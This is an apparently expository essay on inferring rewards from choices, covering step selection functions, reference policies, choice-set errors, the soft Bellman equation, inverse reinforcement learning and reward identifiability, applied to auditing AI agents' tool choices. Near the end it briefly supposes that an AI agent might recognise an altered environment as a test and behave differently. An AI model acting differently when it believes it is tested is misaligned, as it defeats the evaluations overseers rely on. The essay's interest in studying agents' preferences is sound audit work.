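Companies often release a trained agent without the model it started from. An analyst then needs a substitute for that model, and the choice of substitute changes what the coefficients measure. Any error in the substitute also becomes an error in the coefficients. If the substitute's odds of choosing one tool over another are twice the true odds, the estimated log ratio is too low by ln 2, or 0.69.

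The simplest substitute is an even split, which Blankenstein and colleagues use as their standard of fairness. They assembled ten groups of five interchangeable tools, wrote 100 requests for each group, and measured how far the choices of seven models were from one-fifth each. On average, 25 to 37 percent of a model's choices would have had to move to another tool to make the split even. If an agent called one of five such tools 80 percent of the time, its coefficient would be ln 16, or 2.77, against an even split and zero against a base model with the same habit. Comparing an agent with an even split can show that it is not indifferent, but not where its preference came from.

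Another model could serve as the reference, but models tend to share habits. Most of the newer ones that Blankenstein and colleagues tested favoured and disfavoured the same tools. A preference common to both models cancels in the ratio, so this comparison finds only what is peculiar to the agent under study. That may suit an auditor looking for the effect of one company's training, but it is a poor way to look for a fault shared across the industry.

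The analyst can also run the same agent with the objective removed from its prompt. If the prompt tells the agent to minimise cost, for instance, the reference is the agent's behaviour on identical requests without that instruction. This isolates the effect of the instruction well, but it cannot detect an aim built in by training, because that aim is present in both conditions.

A fourth approach follows integrated step selection analysis and estimates habit and preference from the same choices. It uses features such as list position for habit and price or reliability for preference. This works only if the features vary separately, as they did in the steps where forest was the far patch. An experimenter can arrange this variation. For example, Blankenstein and colleagues shuffled tool names within a group, and in another test they swapped the descriptions of the most and least chosen tools.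 An analyst can tell from such data whether the agent responds to a tool's name or to its description. The analyst still has to judge which of those responses belongs in φ, because the fit can't determine that.

### Errors in the assumed choice set

A reference policy weights the options, but the analyst must also decide which options to include. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) examines what happens when that set is wrong. In its example, a shopper notices only an expensive packet of peanuts with flashy packaging and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered the cheaper, larger packet beside it will infer that the shopper prefers flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

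They classify errors in the observer's assumed list of options by whether it omits options the chooser had, adds options the chooser didn't have, or does both. They also classify the errors by whether the best option on either the real or the assumed list was available to the chooser (class A) or appears only on the assumed list (class B). They leave out cases where the chooser picks something not on the assumed list, because the observer would notice the mistake at once.

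The experiment measured the damage by simulating a person choosing paths across four 20-by-20 grids containing lava and a goal. The person picked the best path on the real list. A robot inferred the reward using a softmax over the assumed list, then acted on its inference. Regret is the true reward the robot lost compared with a robot that had the correct list. Reaching the goal earned a reward of 2. Each class had 24 trials.

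| Class | Error in the assumed list | Best option open to the chooser? | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | omits real options | yes | 0.04 |
| A2 | adds unavailable options | yes | −0.04 |
| A3 | both | yes | −0.001 |
| B2 | adds unavailable options | no | 0.228 |
| B3 | both | no | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every class, so most errors did not change what the robot did. The losses were concentrated in B3, where the average was about as large as the loss from missing the goal. A few very bad trials account for much of this, with a loss of 24.7 in the worst one.

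The inference goes disastrously wrong when the path a person chose is the worst one on the robot's assumed list of options. In one case, the person had only two paths, both bad, and took the one with slightly less lava. The robot's list omitted the other path and included shorter ones with less lava that the person couldn't take. The robot therefore inferred that the person wanted long walks through lava, when the person wanted the opposite.

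An analyst could easily make the same mistake about an AI agent. Suppose a coding agent's sandbox blocks the official download site, and the agent uses the better of the two obscure mirrors it can reach. If the analyst lists the agent's alternatives as the official site and several reputable mirrors, but omits the other obscure one, they would conclude that the agent is drawn to untrustworthy sources.

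The figures for A1 and A2 are exact opposites because swapping the two lists turns one class into the other and reverses the sign of the regret. Freedman and colleagues prove that the expected regret is zero when the chooser would pick the same option from either list and each pair of lists is as likely as its reverse. This result probably does not apply to analysts of agents, whose errors are likely to run in one direction. For example, they might list every installed tool whether or not the agent knew about it.

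They advise erring toward a long list, which makes A2 more likely and B3 less likely. The peanut example shows the limit of that advice. The shopper noticed only one packet, so adding the second to the robot's list made the purchase the worst option on it, even though the list was complete. A long list is risky when the agent considers only one option, as language models may often do with familiar tools.

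### An agent that misreads its menu

An agent can also misunderstand the options it has. *Choice via AI* (Kops and Tsakas, 2026) models an AI that turns each menu S into an interpreted menu I(S) and picks its favourite option from I(S). The interpreted menu may omit real options or include ones that were never offered. For example, an AI asked for the most interesting paper in the economics literature might read "economics" broadly and recommend one from a political science journal.

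The basic model's only assumption about interpretation is monotonicity, which means that if every option in menu S is also in menu T, then every option in I(S), the AI's interpretation of S, is also in I(T). This allows some inferences about how the AI ranks options. Suppose the AI picks y from a small menu and x from a larger menu that contains the small one. Since it picked y from the small menu, y was in its interpretation of that menu and, by monotonicity, of the larger one too. It picked x from the larger menu, so it ranks x above y.

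Choices often reveal only part of an agent's ranking. In one example with three options, the choices establish that x ranks above y, but z could be anywhere in the order. Kops and Tsakas conclude that an AI's recommendations can all match a user's preferences even when its underlying ranking differs from the user's.

A stricter assumption recovers the whole ranking. Under "double monotonicity", I(S) lies inside I(T) only when S lies inside T, so the AI can misread a menu only by relabelling its options. For example, it might read x as y, y as z and z as x. If it ranks x first, y second and z third, it would choose an unavailable option from four of the seven possible menus, but an analyst who had its choices from all seven could work out both the ranking and the relabelling.

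If an AI always picks an available option but may overlook others in any pattern, an analyst can't use its choices alone to infer how it ranks the options, because it might have considered only the one it chose. The analyst therefore has to assume or measure something about which options the AI considers before inferring any preference.

Monotonicity is a doubtful assumption for many agents. Kops and Tsakas suggest that I(S) could represent a retrieval step, in which software fetches relevant material before a language model answers. But retrieval software often keeps a fixed number of the closest matches. This breaks the assumption, because a tool on a shortlist of five can drop off when the catalogue grows. Keeping every tool above a fixed relevance score would satisfy it. Kops and Tsakas's model is also deterministic, with one choice per menu, whereas a language model can answer the same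 request differently on different runs. They leave random choice to future work.

### Why an agent's options are hard to list

For an agent that writes its own commands, the analyst has to sample the alternatives. The analyst can sample from the reference policy by asking the base model for, say, 50 commands in the same situation, since random text would be nearly all gibberish. These commands serve as control points drawn from φ, so φ cancels from the likelihood as it does for an animal. However, the sample will contain few commands that the base model rarely writes, and those may matter most for safety.

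Even a fixed set of tools can mislead an analyst about which ones the model could choose. Blankenstein and colleagues describe the usual arrangement, in which software retrieves a shortlist from a large collection and puts only those tools' descriptions in the prompt. A tool outside the shortlist was not available to the model, even if it appears prominently in the collection. Logging the shortlist shows which tools were available, but not whether the model gave any weight to descriptions far down the list.

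Plans that the agent rejected before acting are even harder to account for. Suppose an agent never deletes the records of its own errors. It may have considered deleting them and decided against it, or it may never have thought of doing so. If the analyst adds deletion to every choice set, the fit will return a strong aversion to deleting records in both cases. If the analyst leaves it out, the fit can't detect an aversion even if one exists. A test that offers the agent deletion would distinguish these cases, though it would measure how the agent behaves once someone has suggested the idea.

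### What happens when a tool is duplicated

The conditional logit also assumes that the ratio of two options' probabilities does not depend on which other options are available. Economists call this the independence of irrelevant alternatives. It follows from the model's formula, in which each option's probability is the exponential of its score divided by a total shared by all the options.

Suppose an agent chooses evenly between a web search tool A and a database tool B. A developer then adds A′, a copy of A under another name. The logit model gives the copy the same utility as the original, so it predicts that B's share of calls will fall from one-half to one-third. But an agent that first decides whether to search the web or the database, and then picks a tool, would still use B half the time and divide the rest between A and A′.

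An analyst can test which description fits by running the same requests with and without the copy. With 200 runs of each version, the standard error of the change in B's share is about 5 percentage points, small enough to distinguish a fall of 17 points from no change. Blankenstein and colleagues cite earlier work in which models favoured the first of several identical tools, so the order of the tools needs to vary between runs. They ran each request once for every rotation of the list, which put each tool first equally often.

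If the agent still makes half its calls to B when a copy of A is added, a plain logit will give misleading estimates from logs in which the number of similar tools varies. In the menu with the copy, the agent calls B twice as often as A, and this would appear in the logit as a preference for databases. One remedy is a nested logit, which models the choice between kinds of tool and then the choice within a kind.

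The reference policy offers another way to avoid the error. If the base model also divides its web searches between A and A′, then π_ref is one-quarter for each copy and one-half for B. With equal rewards, the formula for π* gives the same shares, and the fit correctly shows no preference. The analyst must measure the reference policy again on the enlarged menu, because reusing the old policy and copying A's weight to A′ would bring the error back.

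## From preferred next steps to long-run rewards

An analyst with the right choice set and reference policy can still misread a selection coefficient, because the coefficient measures how much the agent values moving somewhere, and that value includes whatever the move leads to.

Take an agent that repeatedly chooses between a patch of mud and dry ground. Entering the mud costs 1, but it leads to food worth 5. The dry ground costs nothing and leads nowhere. With γ = 0.9, the action values are

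Q(mud) = −1 + 0.9 × 5 = 3.5

Q(dry) = 0

With τ = 1, the agent enters the mud with probability exp(3.5) / [exp(3.5) + 1], or 97 percent. An SSF with mud as its only feature would give β = 3.5, which suggests a strong attraction to mud, even though the agent dislikes it. If someone removes the food, Q(mud) falls to −1 and the agent enters the mud only 27 percent of the time, but the fitted SSF still predicts 97 percent.

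The size of the error depends on how much the agent cares about the future. With the food in place, the β that an SSF would return is the action value in each row:

| γ | Q(mud) | Share of choices that enter the mud |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 27% |
| 0.2 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 82% |
| 0.9 | 3.5 | 97% |

When γ = 0, the action value is just the immediate reward, and β correctly gives mud a penalty of 1. A conditional logit on immediate features therefore models an agent that ignores the future. It also works for an agent that looks ahead if every option leads to the same future, because the later value then cancels like any constant in w. This is nearly true when an agent chooses among interchangeable search tools, but not when a coding agent decides whether to run a slow set of tests, since it may run them only because passing them lets it finish the task.

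Adding the right feature can also solve the problem. If food lies behind only half of the mud patches, the agent enters mud 62 percent of the time overall, and an SSF with mud alone returns β = 0.49, which describes neither kind of patch. Adding a feature for food behind the mud gives coefficients of −1 for mud and 4.5 for food, which is the food's reward of 5 after discounting. But the analyst must know which consequences matter and record them, and a long task may have far too many to list.

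Economists want to recover rewards for the same reason, to predict what people will do when circumstances change. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) gives the example of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars heavily. The tax has varied so little that past data can't show how buyers would respond to a cut. Economists instead estimated consumers' preferences under the existing tax and used them to simulate how buyers would respond to other rates.

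### The soft Bellman equation

Let V(s) be the value of being in state s. When an action could lead to any of several states s′, its action value uses their average:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)]

To find V, assume that the agent maximises reward plus τ times the *entropy* of its choices. Entropy, −Σ π log π, is zero when the agent always takes the same action and highest when it takes all actions equally often. In state s, the agent picks the probabilities that maximise

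Σ π(a|s) Q(s, a) − τ Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s)

Apart from a constant, this is the objective for training with a KL penalty, with an even split as the reference policy. Since the probabilities must add up to one, the maximum occurs where Q(s, a) − τ log π(a|s) is the same for every action. Rearranging gives the softmax policy:

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a)/τ) / Σ_b exp(Q(s, b)/τ)

The quantity that is the same for every action is V(s) itself, because averaging it over the agent's choices gives back the objective. Substituting the softmax gives V(s) = τ log Σ_b exp(Q(s, b)/τ), so

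Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[τ log Σ_b exp(Q(s′, b)/τ)]

This is the soft Bellman equation. The ordinary Bellman equation, for an agent that always takes the best action, uses the largest Q(s′, b) instead of the logarithmic term. The logarithmic term is never smaller than this maximum, and with n actions it is larger by at most τ log n.

The difference matters when there are several good options. If the mud led to a choice between two foods worth 5 each, the ordinary value of reaching them would be 5, but the soft value would be 5 + ln 2, or about 5.69. Q(mud) would rise from 3.5 to 4.12. A copy of a tool can therefore distort the choice between the copies and, in this model, also makes states where both are available look more valuable.

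The equation has Q on both sides, so a computer solves it by starting with a guess, calculating the right-hand side, and using the result as the next guess. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves that each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ. Therefore, only one Q can satisfy the equation. With γ = 0.9, 44 rounds are enough to reduce the error a hundredfold, but with γ = 0.99 it can take about 460.

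### Two explanations for random choices

Dynamic discrete choice, the econometric model of an agent that looks ahead, instead attributes random-looking behaviour to factors the analyst can't observe. John Rust developed it in the 1980s to study when a bus company replaced its engines. In his model, the agent always takes the best action, but each action carries an extra payoff, called a shock, that only the agent can see. The agent may therefore choose differently in two situations that look identical in the data, because the shocks differed.

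Maximum-entropy IRL instead selects the highest-entropy policy among those that would collect the same average total of each feature as the observed agent. The reward weights are the Lagrange multipliers that enforce this match. Fitting raises a feature's weight if the agent collected more of it than the model predicts, and lowers the weight if the agent collected less.

Kang proves that these are the same model when τ = 1 and the shocks are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve, with scale 1 and mean zero. The proof has four steps:

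1. A Gumbel variable with location m falls below x with probability exp(−exp(−(x − m))). Adding a shock to Q(s, a) gives such a variable, with a location that depends on Q(s, a).
2. The best of several options falls below x only if they all do. Multiplying their probabilities adds up the inner exponentials, which gives another Gumbel variable. Its mean is log Σ_b exp(Q(s, b)), the same V(s) as in the soft Bellman equation.
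3. The probability that action a has the highest total, found by integrating over the possible values of that total, is exp(Q(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(Q(s, b)). This is the softmax.
4. Both models therefore have the same equation for Q. Since it has only one solution, they share the same Q and the same policy, and assign the same probability to any log.

A shock mean other than zero adds the same constant to every Q and leaves the choices unchanged.

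Records of states and actions can't show which explanation is right. Rawat and Rust doubt that people care about the entropy of their own choices, and note that the entropy term in the econometric model equals the average of the payoffs the analyst can't see. The entropy account seems more natural for a language model, because the software that runs it usually draws its output at random. But even a model that always gave its most likely output would look random if its prompts differed in ways the log didn't record.

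The equivalence also requires new shocks at every step. If an unlogged instruction stays in the prompt throughout a task, it shifts every choice in the same direction, and the analyst may mistake its effect for a reward.

### A step selection function that looks ahead

Neither model as described so far includes a movement kernel. The *linearly solvable Markov decision process*, which Emanuel Todorov introduced in 2007, does include one, and Schafer and colleagues used it for their guppies. In this model the agent picks the probabilities of its next state directly. It pays a cost c(s) for being in state s, plus the KL divergence of its chosen probabilities p from the passive dynamics p̄, the way it would move if no state had a cost. Its *cost-to-go* v(s) is the expected total from s onward:

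v(s) = c(s) + min over p of [KL(p from p̄) + γ Σ p(s′|s) v(s′)]

The minimisation is the KL-penalised training problem again, with −γv(s′) as the reward and a temperature of 1. The solution therefore has the same form:

p*(s′|s) = p̄(s′|s) exp(−γv(s′)) / Σ_z p̄(z|s) exp(−γv(z))

With γ = 1, this is exactly a step selection function in which φ is the passive dynamics and w = exp(−v). If v is a weighted sum of habitat features, each β is the negative of that feature's weight in v. An ecologist who fits an SSF to such an animal is therefore estimating its costs-to-go.

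The immediate costs follow from the same algebra. Putting p* back into the equation for v gives, for a task that ends,

c(s) = v(s) + log Σ p̄(s′|s) exp(−v(s′))

For a task that never ends, the right-hand side includes an added constant, the average cost per step. The name "linearly solvable" comes from rewriting the equation in terms of exp(−v), which makes it linear. Computing the state costs from an SSF takes one short calculation per state.

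With γ = 1, food worth 5 has v = −5, so the mud has v = 1 − 5 = −4 and the dry ground has v = 0. If the passive dynamics split evenly between mud and dry ground, the SSF gives mud a w about 55 times that of dry ground. The formula gives c(mud) = −4 + log exp(5) = 1, the true cost of mud.

This calculation requires v at every place the agent can go next. Here the mud leads only to the food, so the agent makes no choice there, and the analyst would have to learn the food's value from choices elsewhere. An error in the kernel also affects the result in two ways, because the kernel is used both to estimate v and to calculate c.

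For software agents, the model's least plausible assumption is that the agent can set the probability of each next state. A coding agent can choose which command to run but not whether a server responds. The soft Bellman equation is safer in such cases because it keeps actions separate from their results.

### Recovering known costs, then studying guppies

Schafer and colleagues first tested their method on simulated agents whose costs they knew. Each agent's state was the angle between its own heading and the average heading of its neighbours, in 36 bins of 10 degrees. The state cost was 0 for aligned agents, 2.5 in the next bins on either side, 4 in the bins after those, and 5 at all larger angles. They simulated 200 agents for 100 time steps and estimated v from the movements between bins, using the true passive dynamics. They then computed the state costs, which generally matched the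 ones they had set. The estimates were least certain at large angles, which the agents seldom reached.

In this simulation, the true v kept changing with the angle even among states with the same penalty of 5, because an agent facing almost backwards needs more steps to turn the right way than one that is 40 degrees off. An SSF would estimate different levels of selection for these two states, although their penalties are equal. The test is a good check on the estimation, but an easy one, because the researchers fitted the same model that had generated the data.

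The guppy data came from 26 filmed trials, in which the fish started in the corner opposite the shelter. A fish's state consisted of the angle between its heading and the group's average heading, and the angle between its heading and the direction of the shelter. With 36 possible values for each angle, there were 1,296 states. Costs-to-go were low in a fairly narrow band around alignment with the group, but varied less with the shelter angle. For the shelter angle, the cost-to-go was lowest where a fish would have to turn roughly 35 to 55 degrees to the right to face the shelter, rather than where it already faced it. The researchers attribute this to many fish first swimming across the tank to the left.

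The narrower band for alignment led Schafer and colleagues to conclude that the group matters more to guppies than the shelter. Replacing uniform passive dynamics with a random walk made little difference. But they report costs-to-go for the guppies, not immediate costs, so, as in the example of the mud and the food, their result doesn't show why alignment is valuable. A fish might like being aligned for its own sake, or it might follow the others because they are heading for the shelter.

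### What it costs to fit a model that looks ahead

In Rust's *nested fixed point* method, an outer loop tries different reward weights, and an inner loop solves the soft Bellman equation for each set. The softmax then gives the likelihood of the logged actions, and the search continues until that likelihood stops rising.

The inner loop takes the most computation. According to Rawat and Rust, the usual fast solver needs only a few rounds, but the work in each round grows with the cube of the number of states, so doubling the number of states multiplies the work per round by eight. The number of states can also grow very quickly, since ten variables with ten levels each give ten billion states.

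V. Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller found a way to avoid the inner loop in 1993. Their method uses *conditional choice probabilities*, which are the shares of each action in each state, and works as follows when the reward is a weighted sum of features:

1. Estimate the choice probabilities, and the probabilities of moving between states, from the data.
2. For each action in each state, calculate the discounted total of every feature that the agent would collect by taking that action and then behaving as it usually does. Calculate a correction for the entropy of the later choices in the same way.
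3. Fit a conditional logit with these totals as the features, and add the correction with its coefficient fixed.

The last step is to run the regression that ecologists already use for step selection, using long-run totals instead of the features of the next location. In the mud example, choosing mud gives totals of 1 for mud and 0.9 for food, while choosing dry ground gives 0 for both. If the food's location varies enough, the regression returns the rewards themselves, −1 for mud and 5 for food.

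*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Choice Probabilities* (Sharma, Kitani and Groeger, 2017) compared this shortcut with maximum-entropy IRL in simulated grid worlds. On the largest grid, 128 by 128 cells, maximum-entropy IRL took 15,062 seconds and the shortcut took 3,119. Across the timing tests, the shortcut was roughly two to six times as fast, but it needed more data. In one world, both methods did poorly with fewer than 20 recorded paths. Maximum-entropy IRL improved with a moderate number, while the shortcut needed more than 60 to do as well. The shortcut's estimates of the choice probabilities are unreliable for states that the agent rarely visits.

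Counting choices state by state doesn't work for a language model agent, because its state includes everything it has read and almost never occurs twice in a log. However, an analyst who can run the agent could restart it from a saved state a hundred times and count how often it takes each action, which an ecologist can't do with an elk. The analyst could also let some of those runs continue to see what each action leads to.

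Rawat and Rust describe newer methods that use neural networks in place of tables of states and learn from recorded transitions without a model of the environment. These methods still need assumptions, such as a known reward for one action in each state, because different rewards can produce the same choices. But with these methods, the size of a problem alone no longer rules out inferring rewards. Google Maps has fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips.

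### Gains and costs in units of energy

Some ecologists have tried to get closer to reward by choosing better features. Klappstein, Potts and colleagues, in *Energy-based step selection analysis*, replace habitat features with the energy an animal gains and spends on each step:

w = exp(β₁ × gain − β₂ × cost)

This model is called an energy selection function. It has no separate movement kernel because the energy needed for travel keeps steps short. If that energy rises with the square of step length and the animal ignores gains, the model reduces to a random walk with normally distributed steps, which get shorter as β₂ increases.

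They applied the model to 7,526 four-hour steps by 23 female polar bears in the Beaufort Sea. They estimated the gains from a map of where bears had killed seals, weighted by the seals' mass. For energy use, they relied on treadmill studies of captive bears and assumed that swimming takes five times as much energy as walking. The researchers also subtracted the drift of the ice from the bears' movements, since a sleeping bear on a moving floe travels without effort.

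All 23 bears selected against steps that used more energy. With the gain held fixed, using an extra megajoule made a step 24 to 62 percent less likely, depending on the bear. Only three bears responded clearly to gains, and one of those responded negatively.

Klappstein and colleagues suggest that bears can predict how much energy a walk will take better than they can predict where seals will be. They also note that their map of energy gains is imperfect and that the gains may have varied too little to reveal a preference. The median gain was 4.4 for steps the bears took and 4.3 for control steps.

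Another possible explanation is that the model counts only the gain at the end of each step. A bear that walks for a day across empty ice to reach good hunting takes six steps, five of which may require effort and bring no gain, so β₁ could be near zero even if the bear cares a great deal about seals.

The result for energy use also needs careful interpretation. The control steps came from a disc slightly wider than the bear's longest step and took a median of 19.7 megajoules, compared with 8.1 for the real steps. Because the model has no movement kernel, anything that keeps a bear from walking far, including sleep, will look like an aversion to spending energy. Measuring features in energy makes the coefficients easier to interpret, but it doesn't separate immediate rewards from later ones, or what an animal wants from what it can easily do.

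### Estimating how far ahead an agent looks

Most studies assume a value for γ, although the mud example shows how much depends on it. Zheng (2023), in *Learning the Discount Factor in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, estimated γ together with the reward weights for wild vervet monkeys. The data came from a field experiment with five platforms arranged in a pentagon, 5 metres apart. Four held corn and one held half a banana in a container. The reward was a weight for food minus a weight for the distance walked, with the banana counted as 20 portions of corn.

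In 753 trials with one monkey at a time, gradient-based fits gave a γ of 0.98 to 0.99, so the monkeys valued food a few platforms away almost as much as food at the next one. When two monkeys competed, the estimates ranged from 0.82 to 0.99 for dominant monkeys and from 0.58 to 0.65 for subordinate monkeys, across three models of how the rival would act. This difference is plausible, since a subordinate that waits is likely to lose the banana.

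The estimates of γ are uncertain. The likelihood can have more than one peak as γ changes, so a search may stop at the wrong value. Zheng checked this by calculating the likelihood at 50 values of γ, with the weights held at their fitted values. For two of the three subordinate models, the likelihood was highest at 0.01, the lowest value tried, although the search had returned about 0.58. The third model's likelihood had a peak near 0.65, and that model also predicted held-out trials best. Subordinates may well be more short-sighted, but it is hard to say by how much.

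An error in the choice set made the monkeys appear to dislike collecting corn. The fitted reward for a lone monkey walking to the next corn platform is negative, about −3.9 in one fit, even though the monkeys collected the corn. The model could still reproduce this behaviour because it penalised staying still and gave the monkey no option to leave. The competition model had no penalty for staying, and its subordinate monkeys mostly stayed where they were, unlike the real ones.

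A single set of choices can't determine γ in the mud example either. Entering the mud 97 percent of the time fits γ = 0.9 with mud that costs 1, but it fits γ = 0.5 with mud that is worth 1 equally well. Rawat and Rust note that economists can identify γ by placing restrictions on the rewards. An experimenter can do this by keeping the food the same and changing only how long it takes to reach. In the mud example, three versions are enough:

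| Food | Log-odds of entering the mud | Share that enter |
|---|---|---|
| none | −1 | 26.9% |
| one step after the mud | −1 + 0.9 × 5 = 3.5 | 97.1% |
| two steps after the mud | −1 + 0.9² × 5 = 3.05 | 95.5% |

The food adds 4.5 to the log-odds when it is one step away and 4.05 when it is two steps away. The ratio, 4.05/4.5 = 0.9, is γ. The temperature cancels, so the analyst doesn't need to know it. This estimate assumes that the extra step has no penalty of its own and that the agent knows where the food is.

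The same design could work for a software agent, with a useful file in place of the food and a tedious command in place of the mud. But with rewards this large, the agent enters the mud nearly every time in both food conditions. The gap between 97.1 and 95.5 percent would reach twice its standard error only after roughly 1,100 runs in each condition. A smaller reward that brought the choices closer to even would usually give a more precise estimate from the same number of runs.

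## Different rewards that predict the same choices

The delay experiment recovers γ because the experimenter changes where the food is. If the environment never changes, many different reward functions will fit the log, however long it is. This is true even if the analyst knows the exact probability of every action in every state, the discount factor, and where each action leads.

Different rewards can predict the same choices partly because choices depend only on the ratio of rewards to the temperature, τ, so analysts usually set τ to 1. This makes agents hard to compare, because one that responds twice as strongly to price as another may just choose less randomly.

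Another reason is the constant that cancels within each choice set. In a sequence of choices, adding 10 to every option in one set would give the agent a reason to seek out that set, so something has to offset the bonus. *Potential shaping* does this. It assigns any number Φ(s), called a potential, to each state and changes the reward to

r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gains γΦ(s′) when it arrives in s′ and loses Φ(s′) when it leaves. The loss comes one step later, so discounting reduces it to γΦ(s′) and the two cancel. In the soft Bellman equation, every action value in state s falls by the same Φ(s), which leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. Kang proves this and credits the economists Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar with the converse, published in 2002, that two rewards that depend only on the state and action produce the same softmax policy only if they differ by shaping.

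In the mud example, let Φ be 5 in the mud and 0 everywhere else. The reward for mud becomes −1 + 0.9 × 5 = 3.5, and the reward for food becomes 5 − 5 = 0. Other potentials give other pairs, and all of them satisfy mud + 0.9 × food = 3.5:

| Reward for mud | Reward for food | Enters mud with food there | Enters mud once food is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5.5 | 10 | 97% | 0.4% |
| −1 | 5 | 97% | 27% |
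| 1.25 | 2.5 | 97% | 78% |
| 3.5 | 0 | 97% | 97% |

The original log doesn't contain enough information to tell these rows apart. The second row describes an agent that puts up with mud to get food, and the fourth describes an agent that likes mud and is indifferent to food. These two rows predict opposite behavior if someone takes the food away.

Reading an SSF coefficient as a reward also gives the fourth row. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) shows that this interpretation always fits the agent's behaviour. If the reward for each action is the log of the probability that the agent takes it, the soft value of every state is zero, so an agent with this reward makes the same choices without looking ahead.

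### When the ambiguity matters

The ambiguity does little harm if the environment stays the same. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that two rewards rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ by shaping, multiplication by a positive number, and "S′-redistribution". S′-redistribution changes the rewards for an action's possible outcomes without changing their average. Suppose a coding agent's tests pass half the time. A reward of 2 for each pass and 0 for each failure then has the same effect as a reward of 1 for every test run. If the pass rate rises to 90 percent, running the tests is worth an average of 1.8 under the first reward but still 1 under the second.

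*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that softmax behaviour determines the reward up to shaping and redistribution. With unlimited data and the right model, the inferred reward therefore ranks policies correctly in the environment that produced the data. An agent that always takes the best action reveals less. If it enters the mud every time, the analyst learns only that Q(mud) is higher than Q(dry), whereas the frequency of occasional lapses would show how much higher.

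This guarantee fails when the environment changes. Skalse and Abate measure the difference between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, based on how they rank policies in a given environment. After even a slight change in where actions lead, every policy has some rewards that fit it but differ from each other by the maximum of 1 in the new environment. The same is true after any change in γ, provided the agent's actions affect where it goes.

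This can happen when the potential is large. With Φ = 1,000 in the mud, the reward is 899 for mud and −995 for food, and Q(mud) is still 3.5 at γ = 0.9. With the same rewards at γ = 0.91, Q(mud) falls to 899 − 0.91 × 995 = −6.45, and the agent almost never enters the mud. Under the original reward, Q(mud) would rise only from 3.5 to 3.55. An analyst could reject rewards in the hundreds as absurd, but only by making an assumption that doesn't come from the data.

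Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, point out that most methods pick an arbitrary reward from those that fit and treat it as the true one. They propose making the decision with the smallest worst-case loss across all the rewards that fit. If the analyst assumes that food is worth between 0 and 8, mud must be worth between −3.7 and 3.5. The safest estimate for mud is the midpoint, −0.1, which could be wrong by as much as 3.6. They call this worst-case loss the uninformativeness of the data, and here it is large enough that the agent could either like or dislike mud.

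### Fixing one reward or changing the environment

Magnac and Thesmar address this by assuming that the reward for one *anchor action* is known in every state. In Rust's study of bus engines, the anchor action is replacing the engine, and the replacement cost is assumed to be known.

To give the mud example an anchor in both states, suppose the agent can eat the food or walk past it once it is in the mud. Taking the dry ground and walking past the food are both worth 0, and both end the trip. The agent now enters the mud 97.1 percent of the time and, once there, walks past the food about once in 150 visits. Kang's proof turns these probabilities into rewards in three steps:

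1. The log of the ratio between an action's probability and the anchor's gives the difference between their action values. Eating is worth 5 more than walking past, and entering the mud is worth 3.506 more than taking the dry ground.
2. The value of a state is the anchor's action value minus the log of the anchor's probability. For the mud, this is 0 − ln(0.00669) = 5.007. If an anchor led to further choices, its action value would include their discounted value, and the analyst would solve the equations for all states together.
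3. Subtracting the discounted later value from an action value leaves the reward. For mud, this is 3.506 − 0.9 × 5.007 = −1.

The result depends heavily on the anchor. If walking past the food actually has a reward of −2, the same choices imply a reward of 3 for food and 0.8 for mud, so the agent likes mud after all. The anchor doesn't limit which preferences the model can represent, which is why Kang calls it a normalization, but an analyst who wants to know whether the agent likes mud still needs the anchor's value to be correct. For a software agent, the natural anchor is probably ending the task, but a reward of zero for that is hard to justify when training may have rewarded or punished stopping early.

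Anchors that the agent rarely chooses also give imprecise estimates. In 1,500 visits to the mud, the agent would walk past the food only about ten times, so the standard error on the value of being there would be roughly 0.3.

The other remedy is to observe the same agent in more than one environment. Skalse and Abate credit Cao and colleagues (2021) with showing that this can narrow the set of rewards. The delay experiment can serve this purpose. If γ is known to be 0.9, its log-odds with the food one and two steps away give

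mud + 0.9 × food = 3.5

mud + 0.81 × food = 3.05

Subtracting gives 0.09 × food = 0.45, so food is worth 5 and mud is worth −1. But dividing by 0.09 magnifies errors, and a mistake of 0.09 in either log-odds changes the estimate for food by a full point. Removing the food is the better experiment because it gives the reward for mud directly. Observing the agent at two discount factors works the same way, since the log-odds are 3.5 at γ = 0.9 and 1.5 at γ = 0.5. However, an analyst can seldom set the discount factor.

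All these experiments assume that the reward stays the same when the environment changes. An AI agent might violate this assumption if it recognised the altered environment as a test and behaved differently.

### Comparing plans without knowing the reward

An analyst can answer some questions even when the agent's choices don't identify its reward. Shaping changes the value of every policy by the same amount, which depends only on the potential where the agent starts, so the change cancels when the analyst compares two policies. Van der Laan and colleagues use this to show that the log of the agent's choice probabilities can replace the unknown reward in these comparisons.

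In the version of the example with a choice at the mud, consider two plans. The agent could enter the mud and walk past the food, or it could take the dry ground. The discounted sums of the log probabilities are

Mud, then walk past: ln(0.9709) + 0.9 × ln(0.00669) = −4.54

Dry ground: ln(0.0291) = −3.54

The first plan is therefore worth 1 less to the agent. This calculation uses no anchor, and the answer is the same if the penalty for walking past is 2, because the plan's value is then 0.8 − 0.9 × 2 = −1.

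It also predicts what the agent would do if someone removed the food. The agent would have to walk past after entering the mud, so it would enter 27 percent of the time. The table of four rewards left this open because the original agent always ate the food, so its log contained no choice that showed how it valued mud without food. Van der Laan and colleagues prove the general result for any intervention that only removes options from an agent's menus. A safety team could use this result to predict how an agent would behave if they removed one of its tools, without having to decide what the agent's reward is.

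The result requires the same discount factor and the same consequences for each action, and it assumes that no action's probability falls below some minimum. The last condition is a problem for language models. An action that a model takes once in a million runs has a log probability of about −14, but a record of a few thousand runs would probably not include it.

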